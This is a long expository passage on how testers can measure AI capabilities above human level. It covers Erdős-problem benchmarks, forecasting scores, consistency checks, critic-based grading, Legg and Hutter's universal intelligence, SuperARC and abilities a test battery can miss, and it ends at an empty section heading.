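An open problem that an AI solves may still have been within human ability. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* summarises several warnings from the mathematician Terence Tao. The problems that Paul Erdős left behind differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, and nobody has seriously tried many of the easier ones. AI systems have "solved" some that already had published solutions. People also seldom report failed attempts, so readers can't infer a success rate from the announced successes.

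Epoch AI designed FrontierMath Erdős, released in September 2026, to deal with these difficulties. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the ones he considered most difficult and interesting from the 652 still open. He included a problem only if a solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The set contains 68 conjectures, and a system resolves one by proving it or its negation in Lean.

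Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has no human help or internet access, but it can use mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers. A separate program checks that the submission proves exactly the stated conjecture and adds no axioms.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. This difference is weak evidence by itself, because if two equally able models had solved two problems between them, there would be about an even chance that one of them had solved both. But Astra solved one of its two problems in all six of Epoch's attempts and the other in all four, each time for less than $300. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the agent's set-up varied between attempts.

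With larger budgets, Astra resolved three more, including a problem from 1931 about sets of positive whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. Both {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7} have this property, but the largest number in the second set is smaller. Erdős conjectured that in any such set of n numbers, the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Mathematicians had found sets in which the largest number was about 0.22 × 2ⁿ, and Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as you like. This result doesn't count towards the official score because the cheapest successful attempt cost $405. All of Epoch's attempts cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run.

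By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release that month of more than 700 proofs. The list includes solutions from outside the benchmark, regardless of cost or the number of failed attempts, so the 17 don't amount to a score of 25% under Epoch's rules. Later models may learn the public proofs in training, so Epoch would have to compare those models on the remaining problems.

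Failures are harder to interpret than successes. A model may fail because it lacks the mathematical idea or the skill to express it in Lean, or because the conjecture is impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms. Also, nobody knows how difficult an unsolved problem is until somebody solves it. A score of 3% therefore shows that a system can solve some problems mathematicians hadn't solved, but not how far it surpasses them.

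Expert referees can grade proofs written in ordinary language, so the proofs don't have to be in Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom report that in the second round of the First Proof project, thirty referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each submission. For 7 of the 10 problems, at least one submission passed. The contributors had already solved the problems but had not published the proofs, so the organisers knew that each problem had a solution. But referees have to repeat this work for every new system, and they can approve only proofs they can follow.

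### Forecasts that events resolve

Anyone can mark a forecast once the event has happened or failed to happen. A common measure is the Brier score,

(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The grader needs no skill at forecasting, and the scores can show that a system is better than the best human forecasters.

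This takes many forecasts, because luck strongly affects each score. Suppose every event in a set has a 70% chance of happening, and a system always forecasts 0.7 while an expert always forecasts 0.6. On average, the system scores 0.21 and the expert 0.22. The tester needs about 340 independent events before that difference is twice its standard error.

Long-range forecasts are the main difficulty. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) note in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* that these forecasts matter a great deal for decisions, but testers can't wait decades for the results. Testers can ask about past events instead, but a model may have learned the outcomes in training. And if nobody adopts a policy, testers can never check a forecast of what would happen under it.

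### Checking answers against one another

Fluri and colleagues proposed consistency checks for questions whose answers people can't check individually. The tester asks several related questions and checks whether the answers can all be right. For example, a model might give Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup but only a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. A team can't win without getting through the group stage, so at least one forecast is wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

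They write the general rule as

P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)).

The x's are the questions and f gives the model's answers. P is a relation between the questions, and Q is the relation their correct answers must then have. Software engineers already used this idea, called metamorphic testing, to find bugs in programs.

In chess, the rules provide many such relations. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change either side's chances. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman engine that rates positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. In 200,000 such positions, rotating or mirroring the board changed the rating by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of cases. In a position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a move for Black but lowered Black's estimated chance of winning from 68% to 0% once Black had made it, so a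 novice could tell that one of the estimates was badly wrong.

The language models of 2023 were much less consistent. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite should have added up to 1, but the total was off by more than 0.2 in 10.9% of pairs. In 78 of 1,560 cases, GPT-3.5-turbo denied a defendant bail but would have granted it if the defendant's criminal record had been worse.

Paleka and colleagues extended the method to ten logical rules and measured violations by how much a bettor could profit from them. If a forecaster gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance, a bettor can sell a $1 ticket on each for 60 cents. The bettor collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. For an event with probability p and its opposite with probability q, their measure is

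V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)),

which is zero when p and q add up to 1. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 give 0.01, while 0.89 and 0.01 give 0.06, although both pairs miss by 0.1. The penalty is larger near 0 and 1 because an error of the same size changes the odds more.

More consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation was above 0.9 for some checks, such as those on conditional probabilities, but other checks were not very informative. When the researchers adjusted forecasts to pass particular checks, the forecasts became no more accurate and did no better on other checks. They released 3,000 checks on forecasts that will resolve in 2028, which should show whether the correlation holds over longer periods.

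Later results suggest that models now handle simple logical relations between forecasts well but still struggle with complicated ones. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models handled mutually exclusive outcomes correctly. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) found that inconsistencies were still common and often large, especially when the forecasts had richer logical connections. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) improved both consistency and accuracy by using the reasoning behind conflicting forecasts to reconcile them. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites evidence that training models on the outcomes of forecasts reduces inconsistency even when the training doesn't directly target it.

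A model can pass the checks and still be wrong. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the check that the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, but its answers give no information about which events are more likely. It fails the check on conditional probabilities, because the chance of two events both happening should equal the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first, and 0.5 × 0.5 isn't 0.5. This may be one reason why that check was a better guide to accuracy.

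In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 several versions of finance questions with known answers, for example with the wording changed or the options reordered. Highly consistent answers were wrong about 6% of the time, compared with 34% for the others. But most answers were highly consistent, so they still accounted for 60% of all errors. In more than three quarters of those errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version.

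Asking a second model is of limited help, because the two models shared consistent errors about 3.5 times as often as they would have if their mistakes were independent. Disagreement is more informative than agreement. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) explains that two experts who disagree can't both be entirely correct, but two who agree completely could both be right or both be wrong.

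### Answers that stand until someone finds an error

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, use critics instead of an answer key to grade answers. An answer counts as correct unless a critic shows a specific error in it. For example, a model might offer a long proof that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. A critic can reply that n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. The judge then needs to check only that calculation, not the whole proof.

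Marro and colleagues tested the method on mathematics with eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus. Each model wrote and answered one question in each of 44 areas, for a total of 352. The other models then looked for faults in each question and its author's answer, and a single valid objection removed the question. This prevented a model from winning by asking something impossible or ambiguous.

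The other seven models answered the surviving questions, and the author could accept each answer or criticise it as containing an error or being too obscure to check. The critic and defender could debate for up to five turns each. The models not involved then voted, and if they weren't unanimous, people with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science decided. The human work took about 90 hours.

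Marro and colleagues calculate the scores with item response theory, but they split each question's difficulty into the writer's general skill at setting hard questions and how much harder or easier the question is than that writer's usual ones. Nobody has to rate the difficulty in advance.

The resulting ranking agreed fairly closely with results on three mathematics competitions, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85. When Marro and colleagues replaced the human judges with individual models, the ranking hardly changed (correlations of at least 0.98), even when the judge was GPT-3.5, by far the weakest at answering. This suggests that a judge can settle disputes about work it couldn't have produced. But people could check the disputes in this experiment, so the result is only indirect evidence about work that no person understands.

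Critics also miss errors. Marro and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare 3,779 pairs of answers that no critic had refuted, with both answers in each pair addressing the same question. It judged 160 pairs incompatible. If it was right, at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. It judged 14 to 18% of pairs involving GPT-3.5 incompatible, but at most 0.4% of pairs of leading models. Leading models may make fewer errors, but the comparison may also miss some, because two models that make the same mistake don't contradict each other.

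The method assumes that a wrong answer contains an error that a judge can verify from a short excerpt. This is often true in mathematics and programming, where a critic can point to a false step or a failing test. It is less plausible for the pension law. A critic might find a mistake in the arithmetic, but the law's worst fault could be something it leaves out, such as the effect of a future technology on how long people work. The judge would have to reason about the whole law to decide whether the omission matters. Marro and colleagues leave open whether the method would work for policy analysis, ethical reasoning or creative writing.

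More generally, as Mahran shows in *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a grader cannot certify distinctions that it cannot itself draw.

### Capacities that testers can grade above human level

Whether testers can grade an ability above human level depends more on where the right answer comes from than on how intelligent they are. For example, a tester who can't memorise a million random digits can still generate them, save a copy and compare it with what a system recalls.

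| Capacity | Source of the right answer | Can testers grade it above human level? |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and attention | Material that the tester generated and saved | Yes |
| Perception | A faint signal that the tester added to an image or recording | Yes |
| Learning and planning | The rules of a new game or simulation | Yes, within that game or simulation |
| Reasoning and problem solving | A formal proof, or a program that checks the solution | Yes, if the task has a precise statement |
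| Metacognition | Stated confidence compared with actual results | Yes, on questions with known answers |
| Language | Facts in the text for comprehension, readers' opinions for style | Partly |
| Social cognition | What people later do or report | Partly |
| Decision making | Results of many similar decisions | Yes for short, repeated choices, not yet for long-range ones |

A tester could ask a system to predict which of several hundred new employees will leave within a year, and compare its predictions with those of experienced managers. That would test one part of social cognition at any level of ability. Showing that the system gives better advice than the wisest person about whether to forgive a friend would be much harder, because nobody can observe how the other choice would have turned out.

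Long-range decisions have the same difficulty on a larger scale. Testers can check a century-long plan for contradictions and arithmetic errors, and score its forecasts for the next few years. Those checks could reveal a bad plan, but they can't yet show that a plan is better than the best one people could have made.

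## Tests that do not start from human abilities

Most test batteries begin with abilities that psychologists have found in people. Some computer scientists have tried to define intelligence mathematically instead, so that one test could apply to a person, a dog, a chess engine or a system unlike any of them. If they succeeded, testers wouldn't need a list of abilities, which is bound to be incomplete.

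### A score over every possible environment

The best-known attempt is Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and found a common idea, that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They didn't want a scale like IQ, which compares each person with a group, because machines' abilities vary enormously and the typical machine changes every year.

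An environment here is anything that an agent can act on and get feedback from, such as a maze or a card game. At each step the agent chooses an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. Legg and Hutter use rewards because a tester can't explain a task in words to every possible subject, just as one can't explain it to a rat. They acknowledge that a low score may mean only that the subject never worked out what the task was.

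There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones, and they measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. A trillion zeros have a low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. The results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have a high one, because no program much shorter than the list itself would reproduce them. A program can also describe how an environment behaves, so environments have a complexity too. The measure is

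Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and Legg and Hutter limit this reward to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity in bits, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate, and its value, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

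This invented example has only three environments. The first rewards the agent for alternating between two buttons. In the second, the agent can rest at the bottom of a slide for a small reward, or climb up for no reward and then slide down for a larger one. The third is chess. Legg and Hutter describe the first two. The program lengths are unrealistically short to keep the numbers readable.

| Environment | Complexity K | Weight 2^(−K) | Specialist's reward V | Generalist's reward V |
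|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two buttons | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Slide | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Plain average | | | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Υ | | | 0.03 | 0.18 |

The specialist has the higher average, but the generalist has more than five times the universal intelligence, because chess has so little weight. Legg and Hutter likewise rate Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, below a very basic program that records which actions have brought rewards and usually repeats them.

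They justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone says 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, but its next value is 58, and choosing it would seem odd to us. An agent that expects simple patterns will tend to do well on Υ. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the wide range of environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. One awkward consequence of the weights is that running a hospital, which is far more complex than pressing buttons, would add almost nothing to an agent's score.

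### From a definition to a test

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly. If a tester finds a 50-bit program that produces some data, the data's complexity is at most 50 bits. To show that it is exactly 50, the tester would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those will still be running, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. To calculate Υ, the tester would also need the agent's expected reward in infinitely many environments.

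Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a practical test. They compare intelligence with randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a certain set of tests, someone could construct a sequence with a regular pattern that passed them all. They argue that it is better to define the ideal and accept that any test only approximates it. To approximate their own definition, they suggest generating programs at random, testing the agent in the environments those programs describe, and weighting the results by program length.

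Hernández-Orallo had already produced a simpler test in the 1990s, the C-Test, which asks the subject to complete series of letters. One item is a, a, z, c, y, e, x, and the answer is g, because two series alternate (a, z, y, x and a, c, e, g). The complexity of each item is computable because it takes into account the running time of the program that generates the series, as well as the program's length. Legg and Hutter say the C-Test is based on the only formal definition of intelligence they know of that had led to a usable test, but they object that the subject watches a pattern and never has to act.

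*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) proposed an "anytime" test in which the subject interacts with environments. The tester can stop it at any moment and still get a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test lasts. The test adapts the complexity of the environments to the subject, so that agents don't waste time on ones that are far too hard or too easy for them. This also gives complex environments more weight than they have in Υ.

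A short test can't average out the peculiarities of individual environments by using infinitely many of them, so Hernández-Orallo and Dowe restrict which ones it may use. The environments must respond quickly to the agent's actions, distinguish good agents from bad ones, and have balanced expected scores. Without balanced scores, an agent could do well by being placed in environments that give high rewards whatever it does. Each restriction makes the test more practical but moves it further from the original idea of covering every environment.

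In 2011 Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and others gave a simplified version of the test to people and to Q-learning, a basic learning algorithm, and the two got similar scores. Q-learning can't read a timetable or tell that a friend is upset, so either the test missed most of what makes people intelligent, or people's knowledge was useless in such abstract environments. Legg and Hutter themselves had wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms.

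### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so Legg and Hutter define complexity relative to a "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program. Any such machine can simulate any other given a fixed set of extra instructions, so changing the machine changes complexities by no more than a fixed number of bits. That difference hardly matters when measuring the complexity of a very long piece of data.

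The choice of machine can matter a lot when comparing agents. Suppose a different machine has the rules of chess built in, so that chess takes 1 bit, the button game 6 and the slide 8. The ranking then reverses, although neither agent has changed, because the specialist's Υ is now 0.50 and the generalist's is 0.04.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that this problem has no limit. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible Υ on a given machine and also can't be computed. To give AIXI a low score, they construct an environment in which the first action it takes leads to zero reward forever, while any other first action leads to the maximum. They then choose a different machine that gives this environment 99% of the weight. On that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and any agent that starts with a different action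 scores at least 0.99.

They also show that any behaviour a computer can produce, including doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the machine that sets the weights is chosen to suit it. Such a machine gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally until the agent departs from the favoured behaviour, then never rewards it again. They conclude that this kind of intelligence score is "entirely subjective".

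One could reply that these machines are contrived. Legg and Hutter had already conceded in 2007 that the choice of machine could change the ranking, and suggested using only simple machines. They expected switching between simple machines to have little effect on the scores of highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter agree that their own examples are unnatural, but point out that a machine's simplicity must also be measured relative to some machine.

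Requiring instead that the chosen machine and an ordinary one can imitate each other with short programs would still allow a machine that makes AIXI stick to a favoured behaviour, such as doing nothing, unless its expected reward falls below 0.01. Such a machine needs only 7 extra bits to imitate an ordinary one. The ordinary machine's program for imitating it has to describe the favoured behaviour, but "do nothing" has a very short description. Markus Müller tried to find the most natural machine by asking which ones other machines imitate most easily, and proved that this procedure has no stable answer.

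Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, worked on turning Υ into a practical test. Leike and Hutter credit them with a way to fix one point on the scale, by choosing weights so that an agent acting at random scores one half. This rules out some strange machines but doesn't narrow the choice to one.

The problem seems manageable in practice. The C-Test uses only items whose intended answer has a much simpler explanation than any alternative, so switching to a moderately different reference machine shouldn't change the correct answer. A tester could also repeat the scoring with several ordinary programming languages. If one agent scores higher in all of them, Leike and Hutter's proof gives little reason to doubt that result. The proof does refute the stronger claim that mathematics alone determines which agent is more intelligent.

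### SuperARC and the link between compression and prediction

Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues used the same theory to design *SuperARC* (*Nature Communications*, 2026), which they present as a test for superintelligence. AI models taking the test must find short descriptions of sequences of numbers. The researchers named it after the ARC-AGI puzzles, but they select its items by mathematical complexity.

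Compressing data means describing it in fewer bits, and compressing data well is closely related to predicting it. If a predictor assigns the correct next digit a probability of p, a standard coding method can store that digit in about −log₂ p bits. A predictor that always assigns the correct digit a probability of 0.9 can therefore compress 1,000 binary digits to about 152 bits. Conversely, someone who finds a short program that generates a sequence can predict the next digits by running the program further.

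Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary file compression, which looks for statistical patterns such as repeated phrases. The digits of π show no statistical pattern for a ZIP program to exploit, but a short program can generate them. The researchers argue that finding such programs is a form of comprehension. Their example is general relativity, which explained Mercury's orbit without the special corrections that Newton's theory needed.

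They estimate complexity in two steps. First, they run a huge number of very small programs and count how often each short string comes out. Simple strings come out more often. If one program in 32 produces a certain string, its estimated complexity is log₂ 32, or 5 bits. This is the Coding Theorem Method (CTM). For longer strings, the Block Decomposition Method (BDM) adds up the values for the different blocks in the string, plus a little for repetition:

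BDM = Σ (CTM(xᵢ) + log₂ mᵢ),

where xᵢ is a block and mᵢ is the number of times it occurs. A string made of one 5-bit block repeated eight times gets 5 + 3 = 8 bits, while eight different 5-bit blocks get 40. The researchers acknowledge that a different block size can change which sequences count as more complex, and that the method may miss patterns that cross from one block to the next. The choice of small programs also brings back the question of the reference machine.

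### The sequence tasks and their results

In one task, three forecasting models (Chronos, TimeGPT-1 and Lag-Llama) had to predict the last digit of binary sequences. On simple sequences, such as 010101, Lag-Llama was right 70% of the time and the other two were right barely 50% of the time. On random-looking sequences, all three did about as well as guessing. In another task, ChatGPT wrote programs in seven programming languages to reproduce a sequence, and most of its correct programs simply printed the sequence.

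The main score comes from a third task, in which language models had to find a formula for each of 100 short binary sequences. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues sorted the correct answers into three types. The best is a real formula. An "ordinal" answer only lists where the ones are, for example "positions 2 and 6" for 0100010. A "print" answer copies the sequence. The score is

φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100,

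where ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃ are the shares of the sequences that receive each type of answer. Each δ measures compression on a scale from 0 to 1. It depends on the ratio of the sequence's complexity to the formula's, after adjustment for length. A ratio of 1, meaning no compression, gives a δ of 0.76.

| System | Real formula | Ordinal | Print | Wrong | Score φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTM/BDM | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.000 |
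| ChatGPT-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6% | 14% | 0% | 80% | 0.033 |
| ChatGPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.008 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |

Of the 28 language models, 15 got every answer wrong, including Claude 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1. Those three and ChatGPT-5.2 were among the newest models tested, but later models have replaced all four. ChatGPT-4.5, which scored highest among the language models, is several generations old.

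Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that newer models have become worse at basic abstraction while improving on tests based on human abilities. But ChatGPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of ChatGPT-4o, copied all 100 sequences correctly, whereas ChatGPT-4o reproduced none. The larger model probably could copy a short string, but tried to find a formula and failed, or gave its answers in a form that the marking procedure rejected. The researchers used the simplest possible prompt and gave no examples. The 15 models would need to be tested with other prompts, and allowed to check a formula by running it, before one could accept that they have no ability at this task.

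The compression figures also show how awkward the task is. Claude 3.5's real formulas have an average δ of 0.45, or a ratio of about 0.5. By the researchers' measure, the formulas were about twice as complex as the sequences they described, so copying the sequences would have compressed them better. This is unsurprising for short sequences, because even a simple formula takes some space to write. Most sequences also have no short description in any language. Fewer than one binary string in a thousand can be shortened by more than 10 bits, because there are so few short programs.

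The models did much better on sequences of whole numbers. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues attribute this to memory of well-known sequences and exclude whole-number sequences from the main score. Their suspicion is reasonable, but they could have tested it with whole-number sequences generated from new rules. Excluding the type of item the models did well on makes them look less capable.

### Whether SuperARC can detect superintelligence

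The perfect score belongs to CTM/BDM, the researchers' own method, which also estimates the complexity of the sequences and helps to mark the answers. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues write that it "would achieve" perfect scores and that it excels "by design". The same row of their results lists AIXI, which nobody can run. The score of 1 is therefore a theoretical ideal, not the result of another system taking the same test as the language models.

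Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues defend their complexity estimates by arguing that these are most accurate for short sequences and that the models' failures don't depend on fine distinctions. That may well be true, but it doesn't make the comparison independent. A fairer contest would use sequences generated by a third party's secret programs and score every system, including CTM/BDM, on how well it predicted further digits. They also claim that their approach can predict a sequence accurately "regardless of the string's complexity". No method can do that for a truly random sequence, because the earlier digits contain no information about the next one.

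If a perfect score showed superintelligence, CTM/BDM would qualify, although it can't hold a conversation or plan a dinner. That would be a false positive, much like the 960-line program's near-average IQ score. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues partly accept this point, writing that a system could excel at SuperARC while completely lacking social intelligence, common sense or goal-directed behaviour. They claim that compression and prediction are necessary for comprehension, so a high score wouldn't be sufficient evidence of superintelligence, but a low one would count against it.

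Even that weaker claim goes beyond the evidence. The researchers don't report how people do on the main task, and they say they don't necessarily expect people to do well on predictive tests like these. If most people would score close to zero, a low score can't show that a system lacks general intelligence. A low score would be better evidence against superintelligence, since a system that surpasses people at virtually everything should be able to find the pattern in a short sequence when there is one.

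Predicting short sequences can't substitute for planning either, though the researchers suggest it can. A planner has to choose actions that change what happens next, but nothing the subject does in SuperARC affects the sequence. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also note that environments where actions don't affect the observations test prediction but not planning.

Compression can also test language ability if the data are text, and Legg and Hutter describe a proposal to test machines this way. To compress a large collection of conversations extremely well, a system would have to predict what people are likely to say, which requires grammar, knowledge of the world and some understanding of other people. Language models are trained to predict text, so they would almost certainly beat CTM/BDM on this test. The same theory would then rank language models first on text, even though it gives them a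 score near zero on binary sequences.

King's College London announced an early version of the work in *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025), in which the senior researcher, Hector Zenil, called SuperARC "a step towards an objective, universal test". The mathematics of Kolmogorov complexity is independent of human psychology, but people choose the sequences, the small programs, the prompt and the weights. The table shows what happens to three of the published results when only the weights for the three types of answer change.

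| Model | Published weights (1, 1/10, 1/100) | Only real formulas count (1, 0, 0) | Equal weights (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 0.042 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.033 | 0.027 | 0.09 |
| ChatGPT-4o-mini | 0.008 | 0 | 0.76 |

Each set of weights puts a different model first. Equal weights would reward copying, which defeats the purpose of the test, but counting only real formulas fits that purpose at least as well as the published weights do. A test without human categories therefore still contains arbitrary choices. Its advantage is that the designers have to write those choices down as numbers and programs, so others can change them and check whether the ranking stays the same.

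## Abilities that a battery can miss

A battery's results cover only the abilities it tests, whether its tests come from human psychology or from the theory of computation. A system may have an ability that nobody thought to include. It may also fail a test of an ability it does have, because of a bad prompt, a missing tool or too little time. Testers have to look for omitted abilities with new kinds of task, and for abilities hidden by a failed test by repeating the existing tasks with better prompts, more tools or more time.

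AI researchers have discussed both problems for years. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warned that models sometimes have capabilities the research community doesn't know about. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that AI systems learn from different data than people do, and in different ways. A language model trained on genetic sequences as well as text, for instance, might notice biological threats that people miss. (Burnell and colleagues likewise expect machines to have cognitive processes that people lack.)

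### The bats that seemed silent

Biologists once faced the same problem with bats. In 1794 the Italian scientist Lazzaro Spallanzani reported that blinded bats could still find their way. According to *Echolocation in Oilbirds and swiftlets*, he thought they did so silently, apart from the fluttering of their wings. Louis Jurine of Geneva then plugged bats' ears and found that they bumped into things. As Beetz and Hechavarría explain in *Neural Processing of Naturalistic Echolocation Signals in Bats* (2022), this was a mystery because the bats needed their ears but nobody could detect any sound for them to hear.

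The bats were echolocating. They made calls too high-pitched for people to hear and located objects by their echoes. A battery based on the human senses would have had no test for echolocation, and a tester who listened for calls would have recorded none. The English physiologist Hamilton Hartridge suggested the right explanation in 1920, but nobody could test it until the physicist G. W. Pierce built an ultrasound detector about two decades later.

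Even the detector gave a misleading result at first. Gross (2005), in *Donald R. Griffin*, describes how Griffin, then a student at Harvard, took some bats to Pierce. The detector picked up sounds the two men couldn't hear when they held a bat in front of it, but nothing when the bats flew around the room. They therefore suggested that the calls might be for social communication rather than navigation. *Foundational discoveries of behavioral skills* reports that Griffin and another student, Robert Galambos, later pointed the detector's horn straight at a flying bat and picked up a stream of pulses.

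Griffin and Galambos then hung a row of wires across a room and counted how often bats hit them. They tested bats in their normal state, with their ears plugged, and with their mouths tied shut. They found that bats avoid obstacles by hearing the echoes of their own cries. Other scientists were very sceptical. Griffin recalled that the comparison with radar and sonar struck most people as "not only implausible but emotionally repugnant".

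The first clue to this unlisted ability was that the bats succeeded without the sense people thought they needed. A tester can look for similar clues in an AI system by removing the information a person would use and checking whether the system still does better than chance. For example, a tester could remove the names, dates and subject matter from anonymous letters and ask the system to sort them by author. If it sorts them well, it must be using something the tester hasn't identified. That could be an unfamiliar ability or a flaw in the test, such as files that happen to be ordered by author. The tester can then remove one suspected cue at a time, as Jurine did by plugging the bats' ears, and see when the system stops succeeding.

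This works only if the ability affects something the tester can observe. Anyone could see that Spallanzani's bats flew without hitting the walls, but if he had studied only roosting bats, he would have seen nothing that needed explaining.

A tester could also use the predictions from ADeLe, which compares a model's abilities with the demands of each question. If the model's profile gives it a 5% chance of answering each of 20 questions correctly, the tester should expect about one correct answer. Twelve correct answers would suggest that the model has an ability missing from the profile or has seen the questions before.

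### Whether enough tests make the choice unimportant

Chojecki (2025), in *Psychometric Tests for AI Agents and Their Moduli Space*, argues that it doesn't matter much which tests a battery contains, as long as it contains enough of them. The paper compares this to training for a mathematics olympiad, where students learn the reasoning they will need for new problems by solving problems from past competitions.

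In this argument, every possible battery is a point in a space called a moduli space. Batteries that differ only in labels or units are the same point. The distance between two batteries depends on how scores on different tasks are related, where the pass marks are, and how much of each resource, such as time or money, the tasks use.

Chojecki makes two main assumptions. One is that the tested batteries are dense, meaning that every possible battery is within a small distance δ of one that the tester has used. The other is that the scoring rule is "regular", meaning that a small change in the battery can't cause a large change in the score. In simplified form,

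|Φ(B) − Φ(B′)| ≤ L × d(B, B′),

where Φ(B) is the system's score on battery B, d is the distance between the two batteries, and L is a fixed number. If the system reaches a threshold T on every tested battery, Chojecki concludes that it would score at least T − 2Lδ on every possible battery. With a threshold of 0.80, an L of 2 and a δ of 0.01, the score could never fall below 0.76. (The assumptions actually support a slightly better guarantee, 0.78.)

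This is plausible for small changes to a battery. A system that comfortably passes with a pass mark of 70% should also pass with one of 71%. But the assumption that the tested batteries are dense fails when they all leave out an ability. Chojecki's space is divided into separate regions according to how the tasks are grouped into families, and adding a new family leads to a different region. The distance formula also compares batteries task by task, so it gives no distance between a familiar task and one of a completely new kind. A thousand varied batteries of vocabulary, arithmetic and picture puzzles would still include nothing close to a test of echolocation. The tested batteries are dense only if they already cover every family of tasks.

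Suppose two systems give identical answers on every test in a battery, but only one can tell who wrote an anonymous letter. Any score calculated from those answers will be the same for both. Adding more tests won't distinguish them unless at least one of the new tests depends on that ability.

The assumption about regular scoring is a problem even when the list is complete. In the full formula, the distance between two batteries includes how differently the system performs on them. A tester therefore can't know that an untested battery is close to a tested one without already knowing that the system would get similar results on both. Lewis and Mitchell found that models did much worse on puzzles with a shuffled alphabet than on puzzles with the ordinary one, even though the two kinds look very similar.

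Chojecki's own score also breaks the rule, because part of it is the share of task families in which the system's average quality reaches a pass mark. Suppose there are ten families, the pass mark is 0.70, and quality in one family rises from 0.699 to 0.701. The share rises by 0.1, which is 50 times the change in quality. A smaller step across the pass mark would give a larger ratio, so no fixed L is large enough. A designer could fix this by giving partial credit near the pass mark, but that wouldn't help with task families left out of the battery.

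The theorem behind the argument is narrower than the claim about certifying a system. It states that if two regular scoring rules agree on a certain infinite set of simple cases, they agree on all cases. This helps in comparing scoring rules, but it doesn't show that a finite panel includes every ability a system might have.

### A general index and a jump in one field

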